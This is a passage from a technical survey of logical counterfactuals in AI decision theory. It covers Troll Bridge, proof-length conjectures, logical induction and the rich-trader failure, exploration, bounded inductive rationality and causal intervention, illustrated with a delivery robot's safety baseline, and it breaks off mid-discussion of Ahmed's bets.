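In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, one reader restated the agent's reasoning to make it sound sensible. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That would amount to proving that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. The agent concludes that the bridge will blow up, so it had better not cross. Another reader thought this was the right inference for an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge, but the wrong one for an agent that is still deciding.

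Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that putting the queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only weak players endanger their queen and that a weak player would bungle the checkmate, so the player rejects the move. Demski later conceded that a move may be real evidence of weak play to come if there is a separate reason to think the move is weak. The reasoning is circular if the move looks weak only because the player expects to play badly after making it.

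The proof-based agent has a separate reason of this kind, because it knows in advance that it can never prove the bridge safe. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, since it could cross as a calculated risk, and its certainty of disaster rests only on the Löbian argument. The case that refusing to cross is a mistake is therefore much stronger for the probabilistic agent.

Demski thinks real cases of this kind are rare, and he uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals. Dropping the chicken rule to avoid this problem would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common.

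### Short proofs as a mark of genuine counterfactuals

Another approach is to accept that PA proves both genuine and spurious statements, and to tell them apart by the length of their proofs. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ if PA has a much shorter proof of φ → ψ than of φ → not-ψ. This fits the simple five-and-ten problem, where a proof of a few lines shows that taking the $10 brings $10. The conjecture was informal because "genuine" had no definition, so it could be tested only against people's intuitions about particular cases.

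Eisenstat found a case that it gets wrong, which he presents in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent, return 10
        otherwise, return 0
    otherwise, return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
    otherwise, return 2
```

PA cannot prove that act 1 brings 10, so the agent takes act 2 and gets 5. Since PA is consistent, act 1 would intuitively have brought 10. Yet PA proves that act 1 brings 0. To see why, add to PA the assumption that the agent takes act 1 and does not get 0. In this extended theory:

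1. PA is consistent, because otherwise the agent would have got 0.
2. The agent took act 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
3. PA can confirm that the search succeeded, so PA proves that A() = 1, and therefore that U() = 10.
4. PA thus already proves the added assumption, so adding it cannot make a consistent PA inconsistent.

The extended theory now proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it must be inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the assumption and proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0". Since PA has no proof that act 1 yields a utility other than 0, the spurious statement counts as genuine under the conjecture.

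A limited search gives the same result. If the agent checks proofs up to length n, the length of the spurious proof grows only with the logarithm of n. A proof that act 1 brings 10 must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would find it and take act 1. Eisenstat objects to step 2 because it infers a cause, the successful search, from its effect. A causal model can block this inference by cutting the act off from its causes, but he knew of no good equivalent in logic.

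*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes an attempt to rescue the idea by measuring the length of proofs from richer premises. If we assume that PA is consistent and that the agent takes act 1, there is a short proof that the payoff is 10, while the proof that it is 0 has to go through Gödel's theorem. This handles Eisenstat's example correctly, but he also found a counterexample to the new version. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction, which required a generalised notion of probability.

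### Counterfactuals as the agent's own beliefs

The conjecture assumed that there is a correct answer about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Following Eisenstat, Demski (2021) assumes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that there is none. On this view, counterfactual beliefs are subjective, and a theory should only specify which combinations of them are coherent. The laws of probability work the same way, since they do not determine how likely rain is but do require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1.

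Demski writes C(A|B) for "if B happened, A would happen". The basic axiom is that if C(A|B) holds and B happens, then A happens. The agent can therefore refute a belief about an act by taking that act. The agent has no chicken rule and takes whichever act looks best according to its counterfactual beliefs.

This blocks the Troll Bridge proof because the agent can keep its counterfactual belief that crossing would bring 10 even if PA proves that crossing brings −10. The agent may then cross despite the proof. Its crossing does not require PA to be inconsistent, so the bridge can hold and the agent can get 10. Step 2 of the Troll Bridge proof therefore fails, and Löb's theorem cannot be applied.

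One might make the troll punish any agent whose counterfactual beliefs differ from its conditional probabilities. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent except those that follow evidential decision theory, which do not cross anyway.

### The Dutch-book argument

Demski also argues that coherence requires more than the basic axiom. An agent's expectations about what would happen if it took an act should equal its expectations conditional on taking that act. Otherwise a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against the agent, which is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee it a loss.

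For example, the delivery robot gives waiting a probability of 0.32. Its probability of a storm is 0.5 conditional on waiting but 0.2 under do(wait). Suppose the stakes are a few cents, too little to affect what it does with the parcel.

1. Before the robot decides, the bookmaker sells it a ticket that pays 10 cents if it waits and a storm comes. The price is 4 cents, refundable if it delivers. Conditional on waiting, the ticket is worth 5 cents, so the robot buys it.
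2. While the robot is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 3 cents if it waits. The robot now evaluates waiting as an intervention, which makes the ticket worth 2 cents, so it agrees.
3. The robot will lose 1 cent if it waits and nothing if it delivers. To make the loss certain, the bookmaker also sells it, at the start, a ticket that pays 1 cent if it waits. The price is 0.32 cents, which the robot considers fair.

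The robot now loses 0.32 cents whatever it does. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, give a related argument with two scenarios. An agent that follows causal decision theory makes a single choice with an expected loss in one scenario, and a series of choices with a certain loss in the other.

A defender of intervention can reply that the robot should not bet on its own acts at all, as Spohn and Levi would hold. Even if the argument works, it shows only that the two figures should agree, not which one should change. Raising the baseline for waiting from 2 to 5 would allow the delivery that intervention forbids. Alternatively, the designer could let the planner see the controller's pressure reading. The robot's choice would then give the planner no further evidence about the weather, and the two figures would be equal.

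The argument is also weakest for acts the agent is unlikely to take, which are the ones that matter most to a safety rule. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski notes that the loss is proportional to the probability of the act. If the robot waited one time in a thousand, the bookmaker could extract only a thousandth of a cent with the same bets. If it were certain never to wait, the argument would place no limit on the robot's baseline.

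The basic axiom does not help with untaken acts either. Demski's example is a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in a small box. A perfect predictor puts $10 in a big box only if it expects the agent to leave the small one. An agent that takes just the big box gets $10, and it may believe it would have got $11 by taking both. In fact it would have got $1, but as long as it never takes both boxes, nothing refutes its belief.

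Demski wanted further constraints that would make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge where the agent gets good feedback, but let them differ in hypothetical cases like the one in the Troll Bridge proof. He had not constructed such a theory and described his confidence as "somewhat lower" for that reason. His agent would experiment only when the information seemed worth the risk, because an agent forced to try every act would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

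He also suggests that people could supply some of the missing feedback. An operator could review the robot's estimates for actions it did not take and correct those that seem badly wrong, such as a baseline of 10 for waiting on a calm day. This would work only to the extent that the operator knows what would have happened if the robot had waited.

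## Logical induction and learning by exploration

A proof-based agent can compare two acts only if it can prove what each would lead to. Many decisions depend on facts that an agent cannot prove in time, such as the output of a long calculation, so the agent has to estimate them. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to statements about such facts. With it, an agent can know its own code yet be unsure what the code will do. An agent that chooses by these probabilities may still take the $5 in the five-and-ten problem, unless something makes it try the $10 occasionally.

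### A market in logical sentences

Standard probability theory cannot express doubt about a calculation, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A reasoner that has not worked out the digit should assign the claim a probability of about 10%, but if the claim is true, the theory assigns it probability 1, just as it does for 1 + 1 = 2.

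Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day a theorem prover adds to a public list of proved sentences, and the market sets new prices. The traders are programs that use the prices to choose how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Their running time may increase each day, but no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

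Suppose the market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 by then and gains 50 cents on every share it buys afterwards. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains have no upper limit but its possible losses never pass some fixed amount. A gain or loss is possible if it would occur under some assignment of true and false that is consistent with the sentences proved so far. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

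Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. On day n, their algorithm gives each of the first n traders a budget and merges them into one trader. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly with the price. For example, a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

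This criterion implies, among other things, that each price converges and that the final prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can write out a series of theorems, their prices approach $1 long before the prover reaches the proofs. A logical inductor can also price sentences about its own prices. For example, if each sentence in a series is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, those prices converge to 80 cents as n grows. An agent can therefore use a logical inductor to predict its own next choice without contradiction.

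The guarantees apply only in the long run. A sequence of prices that is a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to zero. No program can compute in general how long the price of a provable sentence will take to come close to $1, since such a program could also decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

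### The rich trader and the void bet

The obvious way to build an agent from a logical inductor is to have the agent take the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking that act. Let Aₙ be the note the agent takes on day n, and Uₙ the money it gets. The agent compares Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) with Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and the prover publishes the result the next day. Conditional probabilities are again ratios, but here they are ratios of two prices.

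If the price of the condition is zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set the ratio to 1 for every sentence, which is convenient for their proofs. If the sentence saying that the agent takes some act has a price of zero, that act would then bring $0 with probability 1 and also $10 with probability 1, much as a false statement implies every statement.

A small positive price is little better. "If Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 10" has a short proof for every n, so its price approaches $1. Suppose "Aₙ = 10" costs $0.001 and "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0" costs $0.00099. The implication can still cost more than $0.999, yet the probability of getting nothing, given that the agent takes the $10, is 0.99. An error of less than a tenth of a cent in the price of the implication is therefore enough to make taking the $10 look probably worthless. The theorems require such errors to shrink over time, but the price of the act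 can shrink along with them.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that the error can last forever. His proof uses conditional bets, which are void if the condition turns out to be false. At the prices above, a trader can build one from ordinary shares by buying one share of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0" and selling 0.99 of a share of "Aₙ = 10". The sale covers the price of the purchase, so the bet costs nothing to enter. If the agent takes the $5, both kinds of share are worthless and nobody owes anything.

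1. Start the market with one trader that owns most of the money. The criterion allows this, because it does not say how to divide the starting wealth.
2. Each day, this trader bets that the $10 note would bring nothing if the agent took it, and that the $5 note would bring $5. It bets enough to move the conditional prices to those values.
3. The other traders are too poor to move the prices back.
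4. The agent compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5.
5. The prover publishes the result. The bet about the $5 was accurate, and the bet about the $10 is void.
6. The rich trader has lost no money, so it can do the same the next day.

A trader that takes the other side of the bet gains nothing either, since its bets are void too. No trader exploits the market, so the prices satisfy the criterion even though the agent takes the $5 every day. The proof assumes that the prover works out each day's result before the next decision. If the prover is slower, the same trick works on a subsequence of the days.

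This shows only that some logical inductors fail. One reader asked whether a trader with most of the wealth represented the real difficulty. Another replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse, so researchers often have to assume the worst case. He expected problems found this way to be real ones for superintelligent agents. The first reader also suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of each act above some minimum. That would not hurt the rich trader, which loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10.

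A third comment proposed fixing this puzzle by having the market price every proved sentence at exactly $1 and keep its prices logically consistent. The short proof about the $10 note then rules out the false bet. But people use logical induction for decisions where the agent has no such proof. The delivery robot has no proof of what a storm would do to its parcel, so a rich trader could keep the baseline for waiting at 10 units for as long as the robot delivered every day.

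### Forcing the agent to try each act

Exploration means taking each act with some small probability, whatever the agent expects from it. The rich trader's bets are then sometimes settled, and the trader loses whenever the agent takes the $10 and receives $10. Garrabrant states that an agent with a total exploration rate of ε learns to take the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days. Strictly, he bounds the lower density of the wrong choice, so the fraction of days so far on which the agent has taken the $5 must repeatedly return to about ε or less, but could rise in between.

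The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it can, Demski and Garrabrant explain, it may treat exploration days as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary days. They suggest that an agent that is too sure which action it will take should take a different one. This rule resembles the chicken rule but is probabilistic, and the agent must actually take the unwelcome action occasionally.

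Suppose the robot explores on 1% of its decisions, split equally between delivering and waiting. In 10,000 decisions it makes about 100 forced choices, 50 of them waits. About ten of those waits will fall on stormy days, so the average damage per wait will be near 2 units, with a standard error of about 0.6. This estimate is precise enough to correct a robot that believed waiting did 9 units of damage.

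The robot has to keep its forced waits separate from its other waits. Suppose its pressure-sensing controller also makes it wait before half of all storms, which adds about 1,000 waits. Of the 1,050 total waits, 1,010 come before a storm, and the average damage is 9.6 units. Exploration makes the conditional probability well defined, but it hardly changes the robot's estimate unless the robot conditions on both the coin toss and the wait. The toss must also come before the controller acts, or the controller will remove some stormy days from the sample.

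Once the robot has learned that waiting does only 2 units of damage, its safety rule forbids delivery, so each of the 50 forced deliveries breaks the rule. If one of two acts were a disaster, an agent with this exploration rate would more likely than not have taken it within 140 decisions. A designer can reduce the danger by exploring only the default act. The robot can already estimate the damage from delivering using its own deliveries, and if it overestimates that damage, it errs on the side of waiting. This works for a robot in a yard, but not when the default act is itself dangerous, such as letting go of a car's wheel on a winding road.

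### Acts at random and acts as policy

A random act may have different effects from the same act done out of habit. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that applies for a job as a security guard, in a world where all agents explore. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants a guard who would not steal even if it were safe to do so. A theft that results from exploration may go well for the agent, because the interviewer may not have been able to predict it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. If the agent concludes that stealing pays and makes it a policy, the interviewer can see the policy in the code and will not hire the agent.

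The thefts gave the agent accurate data about unpredicted thefts. More data of the same kind would make it more confident in the wrong policy.

Garrabrant builds the same failure into the five-and-ten problem by adding a large reward for being predicted to take the $5. As an illustration, let the agent receive the note it takes plus $100 times the probability that its own logical inductor gives to "Aₙ = 5". With the exploration rate above, the payoffs are:

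| Usual choice | Probability given to "takes $5" | Usual payoff | Payoff when forced to take the other note |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.995 | $104.50 | $109.50 |
| $10 | 0.005 | $10.50 | $5.50 |

In both rows, the exploration data show that the $10 note is worth $5 more. The prediction is already fixed when the agent chooses, so the choice doesn't affect it. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 note almost every time and earns $10.50, whereas a habit of taking the $5 note would have earned it $104.50.

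Causal decision theorists could answer that the agent is right on each occasion, since its choice can no longer change the prediction. But an agent that could choose its habit in advance would choose the $5. Garrabrant counts the lost reward as a failure of exploration. In a related case he gives, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. If the agent starts by cooperating, its random defections surprise the opponent and earn high rewards, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection, and both end up worse off.

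A baseline can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the depot covers the yard on days when it expects the robot to wait. If the robot usually waits, waiting does no damage in any weather. If it usually delivers, the yard is uncovered when it is forced to wait, and waiting does 2 units of damage on average. On a dry day, crossing the lawn does only 3 units. The rule allows delivery that day if the baseline is 2 and forbids it if the baseline is 0. The designer has to decide whether the default act is a single unexpected wait or a policy of waiting, and exploration measures only the damage from an unexpected wait.

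### Exploring less often

The agent can reduce the number of forced choices by exploring less and less often. If it explores with probability 1/n on day n, it makes about 10 forced choices in its first 10,000 days instead of 100, and their share of all decisions shrinks towards zero. It never stops exploring altogether, so a false bet about a neglected act is still eventually settled. With a probability of 1/n², the expected number of forced choices is less than two over the agent's lifetime, so the feedback eventually stops.

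Exploring less often produces less data. Ten forced choices include about five waits, which leaves a standard error of 1.8 units on the robot's baseline. Exploring less often doesn't help the security guard either, since a rarer theft is still a surprise. If the actions to be explored include a disastrous one, the 1/n schedule only postpones it.

Another idea is to decide early whether to explore, so that a predictor can also learn the decision. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls this a better solution for problems where the predictor cannot otherwise tell when the agent explores, but points out that the agent may know by the time it acts that it is not exploring. Any act it would take only when exploring then has a probability of zero, which is the problem exploration was meant to solve.

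It could avoid this by using the beliefs it held before it knew. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* develops this proposal and finds that such an agent must also ignore other useful things it has learned since then. The robot, for example, would have to plan with last night's weather forecast. The article offers a way for the agent to use some of the newer knowledge, but its author later wrote that the article has major flaws and that its theorem does not quite work.

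In the comments on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one reader called exploration a hack, because a good decision should not require a trembling hand. Another asked why, in that case, nearly all algorithms use it for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The reply was that a gambler who will play many more rounds has a good reason to give up some winnings for information, whereas in a single decision forced exploration only makes a probability well defined. The author agreed that exploration was a hack but was happy to rely on it for now. By this distinction, the robot has a sound reason to explore, because it makes the same choice every day.

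### A separate set of prices for each act

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen removes the division by a small probability. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) Each trader receives a possible act as input and trades on the assumption that the agent will take it. The market produces a complete set of prices for each act. The agent calculates its expected utility under each set and takes the act with the highest.

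After the agent acts, the market settles only the trades made for that act. If the robot delivers, traders gain or lose money depending on how well they forecast the effects of delivery. Nobody loses money on the trades for "wait", even if the prices are absurd. A trader could forecast sensibly when its input is "deliver" and forecast 10 units of damage whenever its input is "wait", and it would make money as long as the robot kept delivering. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a natural baseline proposal and expects it to suffer from spurious counterfactuals.

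The scheme always assigns a number to the untaken act, even when the agent is certain it won't take that act. But the scheme doesn't change what corrects those numbers, so it would still need exploration.

### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not define the reward an agent would have received from an option it did not choose. The agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, states an estimate of that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and receives the reward.

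The agent uses hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each decision and promise a reward for following the recommendation. The agent counts as boundedly rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, it may reject a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate only if it follows that hypothesis infinitely often and the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

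Suppose that in each decision t, one option yields a reward of at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and a fast program can identify that option and calculate Lₜ. The central guarantee is that, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ.

This solves the five-and-ten problem. If $10 counts as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5, the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" yields the reward it predicts in every test. The agent therefore never accumulates evidence against it and can estimate less than 1 only finitely often. Since the estimates cannot exceed the rewards on average, the average reward must approach 1, which means the agent takes the $10 on all but a vanishing share of days.

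Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent takes the action that the highest bidder recommends. That bidder pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) on day n for hypothesis i.

Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends the $5 and promises 0.5, while hypothesis 2 recommends the $10 and promises 1. Both start with no money, and hypothesis 1 wins the tie on day 1. It can then afford to bid 0.5, and it wins until day 5, when hypothesis 2 has accumulated 0.52 in allowances. Hypothesis 2 bids that amount, wins, receives 1, and can bid 1 every day from then on.

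Garrabrant's rich trader has no counterpart in this auction, because a hypothesis can recommend an act and collect the proceeds but cannot bet that some other act is bad. To keep the agent taking the $5, a rich hypothesis would have to match a bid of 1 and get back 0.5, so it would lose half a unit each day until its money ran out. Hypotheses lose money when they overestimate an act, and an underestimate has no effect if another hypothesis promises more for the act and delivers.

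The allowances replace forced exploration. Suppose hypothesis 3 recommends the $5 and promises 1. Its allowances take about 4,550 days to add up to a bid of 1, and it loses half of that bid if it wins, so it can mislead this agent at most once in the first 10,000 days. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount would not be enough.

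They do not want a theory that requires agents to randomise, and they use a version of Newcomb's problem to explain why. Let p be the probability that the agent takes act 1. Act 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and act 2 pays p/4 more than that. An agent that always takes act 1 earns 0.75, and one that always takes act 2 earns 0.25. But the standard goal for bandit algorithms is to minimise regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what some other option would have paid. Regret is 0.25 for always taking act 1 and zero for always taking act 2, so an agent that minimises regret would give up two-thirds of its earnings to eliminate the gap between the two payoffs.

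The theory helps less when a predictor cannot foresee the agent's tests. In Garrabrant's version with the extra reward, an unexpected choice of the $5 pays about $5.50, so a hypothesis that predicts $104.50 for it may fail its tests. The theory guarantees the agent only the $10 it is certain to get from the other note. Two such agents playing against each other can reach almost any outcome in which each gets more than it could secure alone. They may therefore learn to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but the theory doesn't imply that they will.

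The robot's safety objective compares delivering with waiting, but Oesterheld and colleagues' agent estimates only the result of the act it chooses, so it lacks a number the objective needs. The agent also need not test a hypothesis that recommends waiting and predicts a poor result, because that hypothesis never outbids the others. If the agent's reward were simply low damage, it could learn to choose the less damaging act, but it could not tell an operator how much damage waiting would have done.

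### Use at practical scale

Nobody can run a logical inductor on a problem of realistic size, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. They suggest that a version with simple traders and approximate prices might work in a limited domain, but leave this to future experiments. Even the full algorithm is not guaranteed to reason sensibly about impossible suppositions. Before mathematicians proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, they could say sensible things about what would follow if it were false. A logical inductor may do the same before a proof is available, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not show that it does. An agent makes this kind of supposition when it considers an act that its code rules out.

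The auction seems more practical, since a designer could run it with a few dozen hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues say it is an open question whether their theory can help build better real systems.

A designer can explore without either theory by randomising some of a system's choices, recording what happens and averaging the results, as companies do. The average is a usable baseline if the decision recurs, the forced act is safe enough to repeat, and nobody responds to predictions of it. It is least informative about rare disasters. If one wait in 10,000 led to a fire, the robot would need about 30,000 forced waits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fire. At 50 forced waits in every 10,000 decisions, that would take about 6 million decisions.

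## Causal intervention on the act

If forcing a robot to wait thousands of times is impractical, the robot can calculate what waiting would do, provided its model specifies what causes what. In causal decision theory, an agent uses this kind of calculation to choose the act whose effects have the highest expected utility, and ignores what the act reveals about what caused it. Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists is about whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about.

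### Cutting the arrows into the act

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the robot's yard, an arrow runs from the storm to the act, because the pressure-sensing controller reacts to the falling air pressure. Two more arrows run to the damage, one from the storm and one from the act. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes such graphs as lists of assignments, in which the right-hand side causes the left. The robot's list has three:

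```
storm  := yes on one day in five, otherwise no
act    := whatever the planner and controller produce, given the storm
damage := 5 if act = deliver
          10 if act = wait and storm = yes
          0 if act = wait and storm = no
```

To find the effect of waiting, the planner replaces the assignment for the act with "act := wait" and runs the list. The assignment for the storm doesn't depend on the act, so a storm still comes on one day in five, and the baseline is 2 units, as in the first section.

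In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the full model is a product of three factors, and the intervention removes the middle one:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

P(s, e | do(a)) = P(s) · P(e | s, a)

The intervention removes the only factor that contains the agent's tendency to take the act. Suppose an engineer disconnects the controller, so that the robot always delivers. Conditioning on a wait is now undefined (0/0), but the intervention still gives 2 units, because the planner discards the act's assignment, whatever it is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, causal decision theory need not assign a probability to the agent's act.

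The figure of 2 depends on how waiting leads to the damage. A designer can study this without a robot that waits, for example by leaving a spare parcel in the yard overnight. But if the designer relies on the fleet's records and no robot has ever waited, there are no cases from which to estimate P(e | s, wait), and the estimate is again 0/0.

The agent's model can also contain a wrong mechanism that never gets corrected. Sjölander distinguishes the real system from the agent's model of it, because the agent maximizes an expectation calculated in the model. Setting the act to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else, so each real delivery tests the model's estimate for do(deliver). While the robot delivers every day, nothing tests the estimate for do(wait), so causal decision theory does not remove spurious counterfactuals.

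### What the designer has to supply

The do-operator is defined only relative to a causal graph, and records of the robot's behaviour do not determine which graph is right. A graph in which storms cause waits fits the fleet's records exactly as well as one in which waits cause storms. In the second graph, no arrows point into the act, so there are none to cut and the probability of a storm under do(wait) stays at 0.5. The baseline is then 5 units, and the rule allows delivery. The second graph is obviously wrong for weather, but it is less obvious whether a chatbot's refusals make users angry or users' anger leads to the refusals.

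The designer also has to decide what counts as the act. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate model of a machine contains transistors, with no single node for its action. The designer can draw a boundary around some of the parts and treat what crosses it as the act, but this becomes difficult if an agent spreads itself over several machines. They also describe an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, meant to produce an oscillating circuit, turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A boundary around the intended circuit would have left out the tracks that served as the radio.

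Where the boundary of the act is drawn can change the verdict. Soares and Fallenstein mention agents that may overheat because some acts take more computation than others. Suppose that planning a delivery route does 3 units of damage to the robot's battery, while deciding to wait does none. On a dry day, crossing the lawn does another 3 units. If the act is the signal to the wheels, the planning comes before the act, so its damage counts toward both options. Delivering then does 6 units and waiting does 5, and the rule allows delivery. If the act includes the planning, delivering still does 6 units but waiting does only 2, and the rule forbids delivery.

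### The five-and-ten problem with the act as an input

Once the designer has supplied these things, the five-and-ten problem is trivial. The choice of note is the act, the payout is its effect, and setting the act to 10 yields $10. A programmer can build the same operation into the proof-based agent by making the universe a function of the agent:

```
Replace(agent, act):
    return a program that always returns act

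U(agent):
    if agent returns 10, return 10
    if agent returns 5, return 5

A(self):
    search a long list of possible proofs
    if one proves "U(Replace(self, 5)) = x and U(Replace(self, 10)) = y"
            with x greater than y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10
```

The original agent went wrong because "if A() returns 10, the payoff is 0" is true whenever A() returns 5. The new agent looks for proofs about Replace(self, 10), a program that returns 10. The claim that this program gets nothing is false whatever A() does, so finding a proof of the claim could not make it true, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails. In a game with several choices, a version of Replace can change the agent's output in one situation without changing the rest of its code.

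Replace is in effect a do-operator for programs. It leaves copies and predictors of the agent unchanged, as does treating A() as a blank. Functional decision theory addresses cases with such copies or predictors.

### Whether a choice is an intervention

The first section explained do(wait) with a technician who puts the brake on, but no technician is involved when the robot decides for itself. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* objects that a causal model may contain no event that sets the act from outside, as the technician does. If the robot's circuits and inputs fully determine its act, no independent cause sets it, yet the robot still has a decision to make. In other cases, the only independent cause may be a random electrical disturbance, which the robot does not control. A planner that imagined waiting as the result of such a disturbance would resemble the self-driving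 car that associated right turns with cosmic rays.

Even a real technician's intervention can be misleading evidence. The same article describes an argument by the philosopher Reuben Stern, which the robot can illustrate. Suppose the robot thinks it is equally likely to be in a wet district or a dry one. In the wet district, storms come on 90% of days, and technicians independently brake robots on 90% of days. In the dry district, both figures are 10%. If the robot feels the brake, it should conclude that it is probably in the wet district. The probability of a storm then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, although braking doesn't cause storms in either district.

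Stern's remedy in *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) is to calculate the effects of an act separately in each causal model, then average the results using the probabilities the models had before the agent considered the act. This makes the baseline for waiting 5 units, whereas conditioning on the brake would make it 8.2.

*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* goes further and drops the intervention. In David Lewis's and Brian Skyrms's versions of causal decision theory, the agent lists the possible states of everything it cannot influence. It then works out the result of an act in each state and weights each result by that state's unconditional probability. In the original yard, with "storm" and "calm" as the states, this again gives a baseline of 2 units. On this view, do(wait) specifies which probabilities stay fixed, and the robot need not imagine that anything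 intervenes on it.

### Acting otherwise in a deterministic world

The agent still has to know what it cannot influence, and determinism makes this difficult. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic and the robot is going to deliver. The laws and the state of the world long ago then together entail that it delivers. The robot can influence neither, but *Decision-making under determinism* points out that an agent cannot hold both fixed and still vary its choice. A world in which the robot waits must have a different past or different laws.

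In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) evaluates a counterfactual such as "if the robot waited" by holding the past fixed until shortly before the act. In an ordinary case, one then makes the smallest change that leads the robot to wait and lets events continue under the actual laws. The change has to start before the act because it needs a little time to take effect. For example, a match lying still a foot from the striking surface cannot be struck an instant later, because it would have to cross the gap in no time.

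In a deterministic world this change breaks the laws of nature, so philosophers call it a small miracle. In the robot's case, one transistor might switch when the laws required it not to. This doesn't affect whether the weather system is already on its way, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.2 and the baseline at 2 units. The miracle has the same effect as deleting the assignment for the act.

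Even if determinism is true, we can calculate what an agent would have caused by choosing differently. Judea Pearl, who developed the do-operator, restricted his account of counterfactuals to deterministic models because he thought counterfactuals required determinism. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) argues that they do not.

### Bets on the past and on the laws

Lewis's method works well when the agent cares about things like lawns and parcels, but the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets for which it seems to lead to bad choices. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition P. Roughly, P is the proposition that the state of the world in the distant past determined that she would take Bet 2.

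| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie is certain that the past determines her choice. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But P is about the distant past, which she cannot influence, and Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 would, whether P is true or false. Causal decision theory therefore recommends Bet 1, even though she is certain that she will lose $1 if she takes it.

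*Fixing the Past and the Laws* disputes this example. If P means only that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, she can make P false by taking Bet 1, so P is within her control. Causal decision theory then recommends Bet 2. If P instead describes a definite physical state of the world thousands of years ago, the past works like a prediction of her choice, as in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who takes both boxes in that problem has a reason to accept the causal verdict here.

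The bet on the laws is harder to dismiss. A scientist is almost certain that a deterministic theory L is true. She has to endorse it or deny it, and cares only about being right, so she should obviously endorse it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, show how Lewis's counterfactuals lead to a different answer:

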